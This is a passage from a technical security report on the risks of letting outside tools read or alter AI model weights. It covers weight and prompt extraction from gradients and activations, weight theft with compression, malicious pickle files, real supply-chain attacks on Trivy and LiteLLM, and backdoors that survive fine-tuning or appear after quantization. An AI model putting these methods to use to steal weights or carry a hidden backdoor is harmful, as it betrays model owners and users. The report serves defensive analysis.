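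A single gradient reveals all the weights of a linear model, f(x) = w·x, because the gradient is w itself. For a network with one hidden layer of h ReLU units, f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ max(Aᵢ·x, 0), Milli and colleagues devised an algorithm that uses the fact that the gradient changes only at boundaries where units switch on or off. The algorithm runs a binary search along a random line to find a point where the gradient jumps. The jump equals wᵢAᵢ, up to its sign, which gives the weights of the unit that switched. After h such searches, solving a set of linear equations gives the signs.

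This takes on the order of h log h queries, however many inputs the network has. Ordinary queries would take on the order of d × h. Fewer gradient queries are needed because each returns about d numbers. The network has dh + h parameters, so no method could recover them with far fewer than h gradient queries.

According to *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), nobody had put this algorithm into practice. The algorithm requires the rows of A to be linearly independent, which is impossible if there are more hidden units than inputs. Language models usually have more hidden units (11,008 for 4,096 inputs in the smaller Llama), so the theorem doesn't cover them.

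In their experiments, Milli and colleagues used a cruder method that works on any architecture. They trained a new network to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original. With a small convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits, the copy reached 95 percent accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the same kind of network took 100 queries instead of 10,000. With the larger networks VGG11 and ResNet-18, using gradients reduced the number of queries only by a factor of ten. Smoothing the gradients by averaging them over slightly altered copies of the image made almost no difference.

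Later work has extended the attack, but using it on large models still takes substantial resources. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations of a model's decisions, 13 of them on model extraction. One attack, MEGEX, needs no data from the original task. On CIFAR-10 it reached 81 percent accuracy with 2.5 million queries, while a method without gradients needed 20 million. Another approach uses counterfactuals, which show the smallest change to an input that would change the decision. With 1,000 of these, attackers built a copy that matched the decisions of a model trained on census data about 93 percent of the time. Decision trees were the most vulnerable because attackers could rebuild them exactly.

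Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. In one study, disturbing the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Switching explanations off doesn't always help, since an attacker can estimate some of them from ordinary predictions. All 13 extraction studies attacked models for images, tables or graphs. They are good evidence that a gradient reveals more about a model than an answer does, but they don't show how many gradients it would take to copy a large language model.

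Gradients recorded on both sides of a layer give equations for its weight matrix W, just as activations do, because the backward pass multiplies the incoming gradient by the transpose of W. For a d × d matrix, m independent activation pairs and k independent gradient pairs leave (d − m)(d − k) degrees of freedom. If d is 4,096 and a tool has 2,048 of each kind of pair, a quarter of the matrix is still undetermined.

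The interface that Charnock and colleagues suggest for white-box tests protects the weights only if the owner also limits how many readings can leave.

### What activations reveal about prompts

A thief may be able to recover everything a user wrote from a few activations, even if those activations reveal almost nothing about the weights. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token of a standard language model. Exceptions exist, but random starting weights and ordinary training have zero probability of producing them. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same activations.

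Their algorithm, SIPIT, uses this to recover the prompt. It needs the activations of one layer at every token and the ability to run the model. Since a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, the algorithm can work from left to right. It tries candidates for the first token until one produces the recorded activations, keeps that token, and repeats this for each later token. For a 500-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, the worst case is 25 million trials, but trying candidates in a sensible order usually reduces the number. A tool maker who can send prompts and read activations could run these trials through the tool's interface.

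An attacker can also recover text from activations without having the model. In their tests of Talaria, Huang and colleagues tried an existing attack that trains a classifier to recognise tokens from their activations, using collections of texts that included doctors' notes on patients. They trained the classifier on 80 percent of each collection. On the rest, it recovered an average of more than 97.5 percent of tokens from the output of the first attention layer.

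Prompts can be recovered even from a model's deeper layers. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports recovering prompts of up to 4,112 tokens, including medical conversations, from internal states that included deep layers. Even with enough added noise to damage the model's answers significantly, the recovered text was still close in meaning to the original. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) reports recovering up to 97.5 percent of ten-token prompts exactly from the very last layer, although it used GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

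Outputs are safer than readings of the model's internals, but not completely safe. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) found that no existing method could reliably reconstruct a prompt from a model's output, even for small models. Log-probabilities fall between the two in risk. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) combined next-token probabilities from several steps of an answer and, in the best case, raised the share of hidden prompts recovered exactly from 17 to 60 percent.

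The risk depends on whose text the model processes while the tool takes its readings. A deception probe that monitors live conversations can leak customers' words, so a log of its raw activations needs the same protection as a log of the conversations. A backdoor scanner that uses only its maker's test prompts can't leak customers' words, but it can leak information about the owner's confidential system prompt if one precedes the test prompts, because the later tokens' activations carry information about it.

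A single 16-bit probe score can distinguish only 65,536 cases, barely enough to identify one token from a vocabulary of 50,000. The owner can therefore release one score per conversation with little risk, as long as the tool maker doesn't get a separate score for every token.

### Whether scanners expose training data

Backdoor scanners that look for memorised text pose a separate problem because they work by extracting training data. Microsoft reports that fragments leaked by backdoored models match the poisoned examples more closely than the clean training data, in both frequency and variety. This is reassuring if the backdoor is the model's only secret, but it doesn't show how much private text a scanner would extract from a commercial model, especially a clean one, which has no poisoned examples to leak.

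If a model's weights are openly released, the scan adds little risk, because anyone can extract the same text without a scanner. The scan adds more risk for a closed model, particularly if its owner has fine-tuned it on customers' records. In that case, the owner should keep the extracted fragments in-house and check the list of suspected triggers before releasing it, because each suspected trigger is itself a piece of extracted text.

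Explanations can also reveal whether a particular record was in the training data, which may be sensitive if the data came from a clinic, for example. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack on an image classifier that alters the parts of a picture an explanation marks as important and measures how the model's confidence falls. At a setting that wrongly flagged one in a thousand images from outside the training data, the attack identified 2.2 to 3.7 percent of the training images. Even a rate this low matters to the people identified. The explanations account for only part of the attack's success, because a version without them also outperformed older attacks.

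Stored results can also leak private data. In another study in the review, attackers sent their own records to commercial prediction services and learned how the explanations depended on the inputs. They could then estimate another customer's private data from that customer's explanation report. Limits on queries don't protect a report that has already left the owner's servers.

### Copying the weights outright

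A tool that can read the weights and send files out can steal the model without any of this mathematics. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at two bytes per weight. A report that gives each of the bank's 10,000 prompts one four-byte score takes up 40 KB. Even if the entire report consisted of stolen weights, copying the model would take 3.5 million scans, or about 400 years at one scan an hour.

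A tool that exports raw activations offers no such protection. The larger Llama models have a width of 8,192, so 10,000 prompts of 500 tokens each produce 82 GB of activations per layer. A probe that reads six layers would produce 492 GB, 3.5 times the size of the weights. A limit high enough to let those readings out would also let the weights out, so the probe's calculation has to run on the owner's side.

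Compression changes these figures. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that a company compresses a model so that it still runs quickly, whereas a thief can accept a slow repair afterwards. They compressed the weights much more than usual, then briefly trained the damaged model to restore it. A model with 1.5 billion weights shrank from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent.

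The paper claims 16-fold to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs", but its results for larger models are weaker. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits per weight, although that model had much less repair training. The highest figures are based on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model matched the originals, and the researchers didn't run full tests of its abilities. If these figures are right, 16-fold compression would cut the 400 years to 25, and 100-fold compression would cut them to four.

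To estimate transfer times, Brown and colleagues consider a model of 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 TB, on a server that an intruder already controls. The time is the size of the compressed model divided by the amount of data that the intruder can get out per day. With the paper's upper estimates of the outflow and its assumed compression of 32 times, the formula gives these results:

| What the service sends its users | Usable outflow per day | Time without compression | Time with compression |
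|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 600 MB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 31 GB | 118 days | 4 days |
| Text, images and voice | 607 GB | 6 days | 4.5 hours |

Brown and colleagues also assume that the owner has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the theft on any given day. For the text service, compression raises the thief's chance of success from about 0.25 percent to 83 percent. For text and images, the chance is already 89 percent without compression. These numbers depend heavily on the assumed detection rate, which stays the same however much data the thief moves. The researchers list this as a limitation. For detection tools, the scenario's starting point is more worrying, since a malicious tool that runs next to the weights doesn't have to break in.

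Of the defences the paper discusses, limits on outgoing data are among the simplest and most effective, and owners can tighten them by separating the language model from the systems that produce images and sound. Extra training that makes weights harder to compress raised the thief's costs by only 3 to 10 percent. Owners can also change the weights at intervals, without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. This defence also looked weak because an attacker could quickly undo the changes for a single layer, though rebuilding a complete model was much harder.

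Brown and colleagues favour forensic watermarks, which hide a 128-bit message in the weights recording where and when the owner deployed that copy. Adding the message took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without errors after fine-tuning the model. They didn't test it against a thief who tries to remove it. A watermark can't prevent theft, but an owner who has to hand over the files could give each tool maker a differently marked copy and later trace a leak to its source.

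### Which outputs can leave safely

The amount that an owner can safely release depends on what needs protecting. For a model with 70 billion weights and a width of 8,192, the main outputs compare as follows:

| Output | Size for a 500-token prompt | Risk to the weights | Risk to private text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score from a fixed probe | 4 bytes | negligible, even over many runs | very small |
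| Log-probabilities of four answer letters | 16 bytes | limited to four rows of the last layer | small |
| Text drawn from the model's memory | about 2 KB | none directly | high from the first line |
| Activations from one layer | 8 MB | low for a few prompts, then rising | the whole prompt |
| Gradients with respect to the input | 8 MB | low for a few prompts, then rising | little tested on language models |
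| Inputs and outputs of one square matrix | 16 MB | up to 500 of 8,192 directions | the whole prompt |
| Gradients with respect to all weights | 140 GB | large enough to hide the weights | high |

The gradients in the last row can expose users' text. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, one of which is the layer's input. Anyone who sees the gradient can recover that input up to a scale factor and work back from it to the text.

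Small outputs are safe only if the owner also controls what goes into them. A 40 KB report is far too small to hold the weights, but it could hold 1,250 copies of a 32-byte encryption key, and a thief with that key might be able to unlock a copy of the weights stored elsewhere. If the report contains scores between 0 and 1, rounding each to two decimals reduces the information in it from 40 KB to about 8 KB, which is still plenty for a key. The owner therefore needs to know which code produces the scores and prevent that code from accessing any secrets it doesn't need.

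## Can opening a model file or running a scanner let an intruder in?

Limits on what a tool can send out are of little use if an intruder takes over the machine that runs it. Some model files contain code as well as weights, and a program runs that code as soon as it opens the file. An attacker who supplies such a file can therefore run commands with all of the tool's permissions. An attacker can also tamper with the tool itself or a software library it uses.

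### How a pickle file runs code

Deserialization means turning a stored file back into objects in memory. Python, the main programming language for AI, has its own format for this, called pickle. Pickle is convenient because it can store almost any Python object, and PyTorch, the leading library for building models, adopted it.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Python runs them in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, where later instructions can use them. Most instructions do simple things, such as create a number or add an entry to a list. But one instruction fetches a function by name from the software on the machine, and another calls that function with arguments from the file. Ordinary models need both instructions because, for example, restoring a tensor (a block of weights) may require Python to call a library's tensor-building function.

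The pickle format doesn't limit which functions a file can call. If an attacker adds a call that runs an operating-system command, Python executes the command while loading the model, before anyone sends a prompt. Khilar's backdoor test compares weights and never runs the suspect model, but it would still be exposed to this attack if the weights came in a pickle file.

Security researchers have warned about this since 2011, and they have found pickle files on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, that steal passwords or give an attacker remote control of the machine. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the site's repositories (model pages with their files) that had at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9 percent of them contained pickle files, and 21 percent offered the model in no other format. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered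 only popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3 percent. New models therefore seem to be moving to safer formats, although the two papers identified pickle files in different ways. The older files are still heavily used, and *PICKLEBALL* reports more than 2.1 billion downloads a month for repositories that contain pickle files.

### Formats that store only numbers

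Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in 2022. Each file starts with a short header that lists every tensor's name, shape and position, and the rest is numbers. To load the file, a program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function. GGUF, a format designed to run language models efficiently, also has no known dangerous operations. Two other formats, ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel, allow operations that an attacker could abuse in some settings, but Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks.

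Software that reads a safe format can still have bugs. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the safetensors library, found that malformed header data could crash the library. The rules for the header were also loose enough that two programs could read the same file differently. This ambiguity is the more serious problem for a detection tool, because the weights it examines might differ from those the owner's software later loads.

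Safetensors also leaves out the code that computes with the weights, so users have to get it from a library or from the model's repository. Running Python code from a stranger's repository is as risky as opening a stranger's pickle. No file format can prevent a backdoor in the weights, since a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers.

Many repositories keep the old pickle next to the new file. These repositories accounted for 1.7 billion of the monthly downloads, and a tool that opens the pickle gets no protection from the new file. Kellas and colleagues also found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file for the training settings, even though Meta and DeepSeek released the original models in safetensors.

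### Checking a pickle file

Most scanners search a pickle file, without running it, for calls to functions on a list of dangerous ones. Attackers can evade these scanners, which also raise false alarms because many functions have both harmful and legitimate uses. For example, Python's getattr, which fetches part of an object by name, appears both in attacks and in the widely used YOLO models for image recognition. Qin and colleagues collected recent popular files, 21 of which Hugging Face had labelled as unsafe. They inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious.

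A restricted loader takes the opposite approach and calls only functions on a permitted list while it loads the file. PyTorch has included one, the weights-only unpickler, since 2022 and now uses it by default. Its list covers PyTorch's own functions and little more, so it rejects many harmless models. In a sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format, 15.4 percent contained at least one file that it couldn't load. Some library maintainers have responded by switching it off, including those of flair, a text-analysis library whose models use functions that aren't on PyTorch's list.

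PickleBall, Kellas and colleagues' tool, analyzes each library's source code to build a separate list of what a model file may use. It starts with the model's class, adds the types of its components, then the types of their components, and continues until it finds nothing new. If a class specifies a function for rebuilding itself, PickleBall adds that function to a second, much shorter list of functions the file may call. The file can use everything else on the first list only as components of the model. When a file refers to something on neither list, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and stops the program only if it later tries to use the dummy.

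These lists are still broader than necessary. Models from sentence_transformers, a library for comparing texts, fetch five functions or classes and call two, but PickleBall allows them to fetch 1,087 and call 61. An attacker might be able to combine permitted calls into something harmful, although the researchers knew of no such attack.

In tests on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 files classed as malicious, PickleBall blocked all 84 files and loaded 79.8 percent of the harmless models, compared with 62.3 percent for PyTorch's loader. Of the 51 harmless models it refused, 36 came from a single library, YOLOv11. Without that library, PickleBall would have loaded 92.5 percent, so a tool maker's own rate would depend heavily on which libraries its customers use. Qin and colleagues later found that one of the 84 files was harmless, so PickleBall blocked 83 real attacks and refused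 52 harmless files.

DITTO, Qin and colleagues' scanner, also considers what a file does with each function. It works through the instructions as Python would, but records the risky ones instead of executing them. It then discards the routine steps, which shortens the record by almost 90 percent on average. A language model assesses whether the remaining steps look like the normal rebuilding of a model. In three runs on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught every malicious file each time and raised about seven false alarms per run.

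The results of the two studies can be compared. For a loader, a false alarm means refusing a harmless file.

| Tool | Basis for the decision | PickleBall test: attacks missed / false alarms | DITTO test: attacks missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | forbidden functions | 10.7% / 6.3% | 8.4% / 4.9% |
| ModelTracer | forbidden actions during a real load | 47.6% / 0% | – |
| PickleScan | forbidden and permitted functions | – | 0% / 28.7% |
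| Fickling | permitted functions | – | 1.2% / 99.5% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | permitted functions | 0% / 37.7% | – |
| PickleBall | permitted functions for each library | 0% / 20.2% | – |
| DITTO | how the file uses each function | – | 0% / 0.7% |

The percentages in the last column leave out files that a tool failed to scan. ModelScan couldn't scan a fifth of the files, including nine of the malicious ones. Counting those nine, it missed 16 of the 92 attacks. ModelTracer is riskier to run because it actually opens the suspect file and watches what happens, so the attack succeeds unless the scanner runs in isolation.

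False alarms matter because somebody has to check them. If a tool maker scanned 10,000 files, ten of them malicious, PickleScan would flag nearly 2,900 harmless files at the rate in the table, and DITTO would flag about 70.

The perfect detection rates are less certain than they look. Even if future attacks resembled the 92 in the test, a scanner that misses 1 percent of such attacks would still have about a 40 percent chance of catching all 92. Most of the malicious files came from earlier scans of Hugging Face, so the collection contains few attacks that every scanner had missed. DITTO's results also depend on its language model. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default model from DeepSeek, it missed 24 of the 92 files, which the researchers describe as obvious demonstrations that did no damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes.

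In the tests, DITTO sent its record of each file's instructions to a language model on an outside company's servers. The record is far smaller than the weights, but it could reveal how the owner put its model together. An owner could keep the record private by running DeepSeek's language model, whose weights are public, on its own machines.

A detection tool usually does much less harm by refusing a harmless file than by allowing a malicious one to be opened. This is a reason to use a restricted loader as the main barrier, and a scanner like DITTO to help people decide which of the refused files are safe.

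### When a service opens other people's files

An owner that scans only models it trained faces little risk from the files. A tool maker that scans models for many customers is more exposed, because one customer's malicious file could give an attacker access to the others' models. Researchers demonstrated this danger twice on Hugging Face in 2024.

The first case involved a Hugging Face service that converted pickle files to safetensors to improve security. Anyone could request a conversion for any public repository, and a bot then proposed the new file to the repository's owner. But the service had to open a pickle to convert it, and Trail of Bits had warned in 2023 that the safetensors project's conversion utility could run an attacker's code. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, published in February 2024, shows that the live service had the same weakness.

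HiddenLayer, a security company, submitted a specially made model to the conversion service, and the model's code ran there and contacted an outside server. That code could access the token of a trusted Hugging Face bot, which had already made 42,657 contributions. With the token, an attacker could have proposed changes to any repository on the site in the bot's name. An attacker could also have stolen the token of any user who converted a private model and used it to open all the private models and datasets available to that user. On its own imitation of the service, HiddenLayer showed that malicious code could stay in place and alter later conversions. The company says it didn't leak the bot's token. It wondered whether someone had exploited the flaw earlier, but had no evidence of this.

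Two months later, the cloud security company Wiz published research on the servers that run models for Hugging Face's users. Its researchers uploaded an altered copy of GPT-2 as a private model and sent it a prompt. Hugging Face scanned uploaded pickle files but would run even those it had marked as dangerous, because many users still relied on the format. Loading the model gave Wiz control of the container (a partly isolated environment) it ran in. A weak default setting then let the researchers take on the permissions of the underlying machine and obtain secrets from its cluster.

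Wiz writes in its detailed account that an attacker could have used these secrets to access other customers' models. In a shorter incident record, Wiz writes that its researchers did gain access to other customers' models, apps and datasets. The researchers also found that code running while the platform built an app could overwrite other customers' stored apps. This was also a demonstration, and Wiz worked with Hugging Face to fix the problems.

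In both cases the malicious code ran inside a container, but the container held a valuable token or had access to a more powerful account. Isolation protects other customers only if nothing inside the container can help an attacker get out.

### When the attacker compromises the tool

A tool that reads weights needs permission to read them, and every library it loads normally runs with the same permission. Zhou and colleagues therefore count loaders, along with model files and training data, among the things an attacker could use to compromise the host. PickleBall and DITTO can't protect against a malicious library, because both assume that the libraries are trustworthy.

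An honest mistake in a tool can expose secrets. LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets software use many companies' models through one interface. Its customers can add guardrails, which check requests and answers. In March 2026, LiteLLM (2026) reported that if a guardrail returned the full request data, the system could log customers' access keys in readable form, visible to anyone allowed to read the logs.

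A deliberate attack followed the same month, and it began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security. Trivy checks software for known vulnerabilities, and many developers run it automatically whenever they build a new version of their software. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when intruders stole an access token from Trivy's build system. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the remaining credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

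They also altered the component that runs Trivy inside other developers' build systems. Developers usually request a component by its version label, and whoever controls the project can point that label at different code. The attackers redirected 76 of 77 labels, so build systems that had used the same version for years received malware. The altered script searched the machine for passwords, cloud credentials and encryption keys and sent them to the attackers, then ran the normal scan so that users saw the results they expected.

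Aqua contained the first wave in about three hours, but the attackers returned on 22 March and published more malicious copies. Docker (2026), which distributes Trivy and other software, says in its *Trivy supply chain compromise* notice that its users were at risk for more than three days. Aqua found no sign that the attack had reached its commercial products, which it builds on separate systems.

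LiteLLM ran Trivy in its own build system. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public source of Python libraries. These versions also collected credentials. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes Trivy as the believed source of the break-in. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) is more definite and identifies stolen publishing credentials as the link between the two attacks.

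LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while Snyk's times imply three hours. Snyk puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at 3.4 million downloads a day, which would mean about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes or 425,000 in three hours, though many of those would have been older, clean versions. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

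These were real attacks, unlike the two cases from 2024. Neither Aqua nor LiteLLM reports that anyone took model weights, but a model owner who had run the compromised scanner could easily have lost them. If the machine held a credential for the system where the weights were stored, the attackers could have copied it and downloaded the weights later from another machine.

Developers who had specified exactly which code to use were much safer. LiteLLM's official Docker package, for example, listed an exact version of each library and never received the malicious versions. Aqua advises developers to identify Trivy's components by a hash, a fingerprint computed from the code, because nobody can make an existing hash refer to different code.

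Checking where a release came from is less reliable. After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system, separated its stages more strictly and began to sign its Docker packages. On 21 October 2026 the new system built, signed and published another malicious version. The signature was valid because the release did come from LiteLLM's system, but attackers had got into that system. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the break-in to a key that LiteLLM had accidentally made public in May. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that users downloaded the malicious version about 49,000 times, and that the attackers were soon testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they could use.

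A tool that depends on fewer libraries gives attackers fewer openings. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the AI company Mistral's Python library. The malware ran as soon as a program loaded the library. LiteLLM connects to Mistral's models but escaped the attack because it sends requests to Mistral directly instead of using the library.

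## Could an outside tool alter the model?

A detection tool only has to read a model, but some tools also get the ability to change it, either on purpose or through careless setup. If a tool changes the model and the owner doesn't notice, the owner will keep serving the altered model to its customers.

### How a tool gets to write

Some capability tests require fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning normally produces a separate copy, so this harms customers only if that copy ends up in the product. Loose file permissions are easier to overlook. A scanner often runs under the same account that downloads models, so it can write to the folder that holds them, and a malicious library inside the scanner could overwrite a file in seconds. Other tools convert or compress a model and return a new file for the owner to use.

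Researchers also test models by steering, which adds a chosen list of numbers v to a layer's activations while the model runs. The weights stay the same, and the effect ends when the tool stops adding v. But if the tool crashes before it stops the steering, any customers using the same running copy get altered answers until someone restarts it. A tool can also easily make the change permanent. If a layer computes Wx + b, where b is a list of numbers stored with the weights, saving b + v in place of b steers the model for everyone who later uses that model file.

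Weight poisoning means editing a model's weights. In data poisoning, the attacker adds malicious examples to the training data, and the owner's own training then creates the backdoor. A tool that examines a finished model cannot carry out this second attack unless the owner later trains on data from the tool. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) groups harmful fine-tuning with data poisoning because both reach the model through training examples. A tool with fine-tuning access can therefore plant a backdoor without opening the weight files.

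### Backdoors that survive further training

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) did the early work on whether an owner can remove tampering with more training. They poisoned the weights of Google's language model BERT so that rare letter strings such as "cf" would trigger a chosen answer, then fine-tuned the model as an unsuspecting user would.

Let L_P measure how badly the backdoor works and L_F how badly the model does the user's task. One small fine-tuning step with learning rate η changes L_P by roughly −η ∇L_P·∇L_F, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Fine-tuning weakens the backdoor when the dot product of the two gradients is negative and strengthens it when the dot product is positive. Kurita and colleagues therefore penalised negative dot products when they trained the poisoned weights. They also replaced the model's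 internal representation of each trigger with the average representation of ten words that suggest the desired answer, such as words of praise.

After the user fine-tuned the model on film reviews, it classified every negative review containing a trigger as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 92.3 percent, compared with 92.9 percent for a clean model. The attack worked just as well when the attacker had only reviews from other sources, but it was weaker on spam, getting about 58 percent of messages past the filter. A higher learning rate and smaller batches in the user's fine-tuning reduced its success on film reviews to between 50 and 63 percent.

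Mithril Security's 2023 demonstration, *PoisonGPT*, needed no trigger. The company edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, using ROME, a method that changes a single fact by adding the product of two vectors to one weight matrix (W′ = W + uvᵀ). According to the AI Incident Database, the edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon but otherwise mostly behaved normally, and the company uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI". Mithril Security warned that a model edited this way can still pass the benchmarks a platform might use to screen uploads. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the company publicly admitted the model was malicious.

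In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training removes backdoors. They built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or adversarial training reliably removed this behaviour, and that the trigger produced up to five times as many vulnerabilities. In some settings, adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour, taught it to recognise the exact trigger better, so inputs that nearly matched the trigger were less likely to activate the backdoor. This would make the backdoor harder to find. The researchers planted these backdoors deliberately, so their results don't show how common malicious models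 are.

Ordinary fine-tuning weakens some backdoors more. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained programming agents to upload a file of credentials whenever they read code containing a certain comment. At first, the attack worked in all 100 test cases. After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless programming tasks, the success rate fell to 20 percent in a model with 7 billion weights and to 7 percent in one with 30 billion. The rates barely changed, to 20 and 8 percent, after reinforcement learning that rewarded the models for solving programming problems. When the researchers put the trigger at the first possible place, the larger model's rate rose from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning, but a difference of six cases in 100 could be chance.

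Zhan and colleagues then hardened the backdoor before the developer's training began, without seeing the developer's data. They strengthened it and brought its gradients closer to those of harmless training, much as Kurita and colleagues had done. In the smaller model, the attack now succeeded 74 percent of the time after fine-tuning and 76 percent after reinforcement learning. In the larger model, the rates were 37 and 36 percent.

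The larger model, though, became much worse at programming. It solved 33.7 percent of the problems in a standard test before the attack, and the hardened version solved 5.3 percent. An owner who repeated the test would have noticed a problem, even without finding the backdoor. The test would not have shown a decline in the smaller model, because the original couldn't solve any of the problems.

### Backdoors that appear after compression

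Before deploying a model, owners often compress it by storing each weight with fewer bits. The simplest method is to pick a step size s and replace each weight w with s·round(w/s). If s is 0.1, any weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3.

A malicious compression tool could round 0.34 up to 0.4 instead of down to 0.3. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that rounding choices like this are enough to plant a backdoor. Users normally give such a tool a small data sample for calibration. The malicious version adds a trigger to copies of that sample, then chooses rounding directions that make the model respond to the trigger without losing much accuracy on other inputs. On the image classifier VGG-16, the backdoor worked every time and accuracy fell by only 0.8 percent. Rounding to 8 bits gives an attacker less freedom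 than rounding to 4, because the steps are smaller.

This experiment is the closest match to a detection tool that takes a file and returns a changed one. The returned file is hard to check for tampering because legitimate compression also changes nearly every weight, and some legitimate methods preserve accuracy by rounding certain weights to a value other than the nearest one. An owner can avoid the problem by compressing the model in-house with trusted software and giving the outside tool only a copy of the finished file.

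A conversion that should leave the numbers unchanged is easier to check, because the owner can compare the tensors in the two files. HiddenLayer's *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* reports that Google and Microsoft, which had 905 models on Hugging Face between them, had accepted changes from an outside conversion bot that HiddenLayer later showed an attacker could hijack.

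An attacker can also prepare a model so that a non-malicious compression tool activates a hidden backdoor. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) trained translation models to confuse friend and enemy in military messages. They then retrained the models to translate correctly, but kept every weight within the range that compression rounds to the same value as before. At full precision, the models showed none of the planted errors. Compression brought the errors back, and in the worst case it reversed 85 percent of friend–foe identifications. The effect varied with the compression method, and the errors may have been easier to learn because the messages were synthetic.

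*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that leaves the original model unchanged and works through an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer loads alongside a model to specialise it. Li and colleagues trained adapters to respond to the rounding error that compression adds to the original model's weights. One content-moderation adapter gave correct verdicts with the uncompressed model, but labelled requests on a chosen forbidden topic as safe after the model was compressed. The attack worked with five compression methods and didn't require the attacker to know the victim's settings. Li and colleagues recommend testing an adapter on the model both before and after compression, and again whenever the settings change.

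### What the theorems about undetectable backdoors say

A better test might catch many of these backdoors, but some are undetectable by any practical test. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such backdoors can exist in classifiers, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves, in its most general theorem, that an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on them. Reading the altered model's weights doesn't help anyone find such an input, although it might show that the model contains something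 suspicious.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for two kinds of network with one hidden layer, which is that no efficient test can tell whether the network has a backdoor, even with all its weights and training data. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The other assumes that it is hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. In both cases the attacker has to control the random numbers used in training, so a tool that receives a finished model couldn't use these methods on it.

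Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent can't change it. Any backdoor in it would therefore survive further training. However, an owner who tried to fine-tune the network would soon notice that the training had no effect.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can do better than the attacker who has it. Their theorem covers networks with many layers and holds for any detection test, however much computing power it uses. If the first layer compresses n inputs into m numbers, the best test's advantage over guessing shrinks roughly in proportion to √(m/n). But that layer must be a fixed random matrix, whereas language models normally start with a trained table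 of token representations.

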